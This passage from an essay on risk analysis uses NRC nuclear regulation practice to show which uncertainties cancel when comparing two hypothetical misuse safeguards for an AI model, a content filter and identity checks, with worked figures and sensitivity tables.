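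The technique reduces the variance of the difference between two systems when both respond to the inputs in the same direction. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports that, in experiments with a typical inventory model, the technique produced a negative correlation and increased the variance. This could happen with safeguards if the developer doesn't know how many attackers prefer disguising requests to forging documents, since the filter does worse and the checks do better when more attackers choose disguise. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of 57 would rise to 69. The developer should still draw the input once for both safeguards, because the extra uncertainty is real.

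### Changes in core damage frequency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long judged changes in risk. When the owner of a nuclear plant wants to relax a requirement, such as how often to inspect certain welds, it can submit an estimate of the change in core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that the estimates before and after the change come from the same model, so the difference between them is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either estimate alone. The uncertainty in the frequency itself typically spans a factor of ten or more.

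A risk that is the same before and after a change cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that earthquakes cause between 10 and 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, and that less frequent pump maintenance would raise pump-related accidents from 4 to 4.4. The total before the change could be anywhere from 14 to 104, but the increase is 0.4 whatever the earthquake risk. An error in the pump figures doesn't cancel. If both should be twice as high, the increase is 0.8.

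NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets approximate limits on the increase.

| Increase per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100 |
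| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

Fleming (2003), in *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, a report for the NRC's safety advisers, describes an analysis of relaxed inspections for repaired welds. Uncertainties about accidents that the welds could not affect cancelled out, but the estimated change in risk was still uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The analysts could nevertheless be more than 99.9% confident that the change was below the NRC's limit, because the estimate was so far below it.

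Shared uncertainty can also add to risk within a single estimate. If two valves have the same unknown failure rate, the NRC's guide tells analysts to draw that rate once for both. Fleming reports that not doing so had led some plants to underestimate the frequency of large early releases of radiation by a factor of three to ten. A developer that installs two safeguards together can make the same mistake. Suppose each safeguard's bypass probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and attackers' general competence determines which value applies to both. Multiplying the two averages of 0.4 suggests that 16% of attackers get past the pair, but the correct figure is 25%, the average of 1% and 49%.

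### Whether relative results are more reliable

Critics of nuclear risk assessment have found comparisons that were badly wrong. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2000) points to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but the figure fell to two after some recalculation.

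The two Tennessee figures don't refute the argument for judging changes, because they came from separate assessments, whereas the NRC compares a plant with itself in one model. But a regulator that receives a separate study of each safeguard could be misled, because *K* cancels only if both studies use the same value. If the filter's maker assumes 100 expected deaths a year and the maker of the checks assumes 200, the checks will appear to cost $2.5 million per death averted, less than the filter's $2.63 million.

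*Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) shows that a bias can distort a comparison even within one model. Suppose a plant has two independent barriers, and the best estimate is that each fails once in 1,000 demands. Taking one out of service for maintenance then makes system failure 1,000 times as likely. An analyst who cautiously assumes one failure in 100 for both barriers will find that it becomes only 100 times as likely. If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, those hours account for 58% of the annual risk on the best estimates but 12% on the cautious ones, so an owner who relies on the cautious estimates may give maintenance too little attention.

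The cautious assumption makes the relative increase in risk look ten times too small but the absolute increase look about ten times too large. A regulator that limits absolute increases, as the NRC does, would therefore err on the side of safety.

A ranking can also be wrong because the analyst was more cautious about one safeguard than another. The NRC's guide warns that analysts often treat minor hazards more conservatively than major ones, and that this is a particular concern when they rank contributors to risk. A developer might have a well-tested figure for the filter but use a pessimistic guess for the checks, such as a bypass probability of 0.4. At a 5% chance of the severe state, the filter then has the higher expected net benefit, at $629 million against $570 million. If the best estimate of the checks' bypass probability were 0.2, using it would raise their expected net benefit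 to $860 million and rank them above the filter.

### Where cancellation fails

A factor doesn't cancel if the safeguards act on different pathways. In the example where the filter covers only biology and the checks cover only a hacking tool, suppose the threat on each pathway is independently equally likely to be half or double its estimate. The checks then cost less per death averted than the filter in one case out of four. Separate draws are correct here because there are two unknown threats.

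When the uncertainty is about which group of attackers causes the harm, a perfect correlation between the safeguards' effects doesn't guarantee that it cancels out. The filter and the checks both avert more deaths in the severe state than in the ordinary one, so the correlation between their effects across the two states is exactly 1, but their ranking reverses from one state to the other. At a 30% chance of the severe state, the standard deviation of the difference between their effects is 184 deaths, nearly three times the filter's own 63. Most of the shared uncertainty remains in the difference because it affects the checks much more than the filter.

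Uncertainties about how easily attackers can bypass each safeguard often have unrelated causes. For example, somebody may publish a trick that defeats the filter without affecting the supply of stolen identities. If the trick raised novices' chance of getting past the filter above 55%, the identity checks would cost less per death averted than the filter. Knowing that both safeguards face the same number of attackers wouldn't help the developer judge how likely such a trick is.

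Net benefit brings back the scale of harm. The checks have the higher net benefit when

$10M × *K* × (*g* − *f*) > $100M

where $100 million is their extra cost. *K* multiplies only the left side, so it doesn't cancel. If novices cause 35% of the harm, the checks prevent 15.5 more deaths out of every 100, and they are worth the extra cost only if *K* is above about 65. On cost per death averted, the filter ranks first at any *K*.

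### What a stable order leaves open

The filter has the better ratio even when the threat is too small for either safeguard to be worth its cost. With 1,000 expected deaths a year and the ordinary mix of attackers, the filter is well worth its cost, but 240 people a year still die. A regulator might reasonably block the model's release over that remaining harm, but would need an estimate of *K* to make that judgement.

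The NRC doesn't rely on changes in risk alone either. Its guide lets reactor owners omit the total core damage frequency when the increase is very small, but if there are signs that the total is considerably above 100 per million reactor-years, the focus should be on reducing it. Proposed changes to a plant must also preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins. An AI regulator could similarly compare safeguards to choose one, then use a separate limit on remaining harm to decide whether it is enough.

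### A test for each input

The analyst can find out which inputs cancel by changing one at a time and recalculating the comparison between the two safeguards. The table shows the results for the ordinary state. An input cancels on cost-effectiveness if the ratio in the fourth column stays at 1.90, and on net benefit if the filter's lead stays at $260 million.

| Change | Filter, deaths averted | Checks, deaths averted | Checks' cost per death ÷ filter's | Filter's lead in net benefit |
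|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 60 | 1.90 | $260M |
| Twice as many attempts by everyone | 152 | 120 | 1.90 | $420M |
| Twice as many attempts by novices | 148 | 108 | 2.06 | $500M |
| Twice as many attempts by skilled attackers | 80 | 72 | 1.67 | $180M |
| Novices bypass the filter twice as often | 68 | 60 | 1.70 | $180M |
| Both safeguards cost $50M more | 76 | 60 | 1.77 | $260M |

No input in the table cancels from both the ratio and the difference in net benefit. The total number of attempts cancels only from the ratio, and an equal extra cost, such as staff whom either safeguard would need, cancels only from the difference.

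An input that doesn't cancel may still not change which safeguard ranks higher. The analyst can check by plotting the filter's lead in net benefit over the input's whole plausible range. A flat line means the input cancels. A sloping line that stays above zero means it affects only the size of the lead, and a line that crosses zero means it can change the choice. The analyst should repeat the plot with the other inputs at less favourable values. With the ordinary mix, the filter has the higher net benefit at every *K*, but with novices causing 35% of the harm, the line crosses zero when *K* is about 65 deaths.

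Uncertainty about the chance of the severe state does not cancel out. As that chance rises from the colleague's 3% to the developer's 30%, the filter goes from $139 million ahead in expected net benefit to $946 million behind. The two could ignore their differences about the total number of attempts when ranking by cost per death averted, but their main disagreement, over the chance of the severe state, remains when they compare the safeguards.
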